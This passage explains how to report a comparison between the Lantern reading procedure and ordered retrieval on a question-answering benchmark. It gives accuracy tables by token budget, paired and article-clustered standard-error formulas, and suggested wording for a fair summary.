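| Main comparison, chosen in advance | At 2,000† tokens, Lantern 91.9%† (1,917† correct) and retrieval 90.1%† (1,880† correct) |
| Questions where they differ | Only Lantern right on 122†, only retrieval right on 85† |
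| Lead | 1.8† points, 95% interval 0.2† to 3.3†, calculated by article |
| Questions X-1 missed closed-book | Lantern 760† of 876† correct, retrieval 731† of 876† |
| Preparation | Lantern reads each article once beforehand, which adds about 320† tokens per question |

The team also reports the scores at other budgets, in per cent, counting the tokens from all of an agent's calls:

| Procedure | 1,000† tokens | 2,000† tokens | 4,000† tokens | Whole article, 5,800† tokens |
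|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 86.9† | 91.9† | 93.0† | not run |
| Ordered retrieval | 86.0† | 90.1† | 92.6† | not run |
| Full-context reading | not run | not run | not run | 94.0† |

The interval comes from the questions where the two systems differ. If b is the number that only Lantern got right, c the number that only retrieval got right, and n the total, the standard error of the lead is

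standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives 0.69† points, but it treats the questions as independent, and there are about 18 on each article. To allow for that, the team calculates the lead article by article:

standard error by article = √( Σⱼ (Dⱼ − nⱼ × d)² ) / n

Dⱼ is how many more questions Lantern got right than retrieval on article j, nⱼ is the number of questions on that article, and d is the overall lead as a fraction. If the result is 0.80† points, the interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 × 0.80†. The team could instead get the interval by resampling. For their paired intervals on MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues drew random samples of whole questions, keeping all the results for each question together. Here the team would draw whole articles.

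The team could then write: "With X-1, Lantern scored 1.8† points higher than ordered retrieval at 2,000† tokens per question, and 0.4† points higher at 4,000†. Reading the whole article scored 2.1† points higher than Lantern at 2,000† tokens, but used about 2.5† times as much text as Lantern did, counting Lantern's preparation." Without the second sentence, readers could easily think Lantern was the most accurate way to answer these questions.
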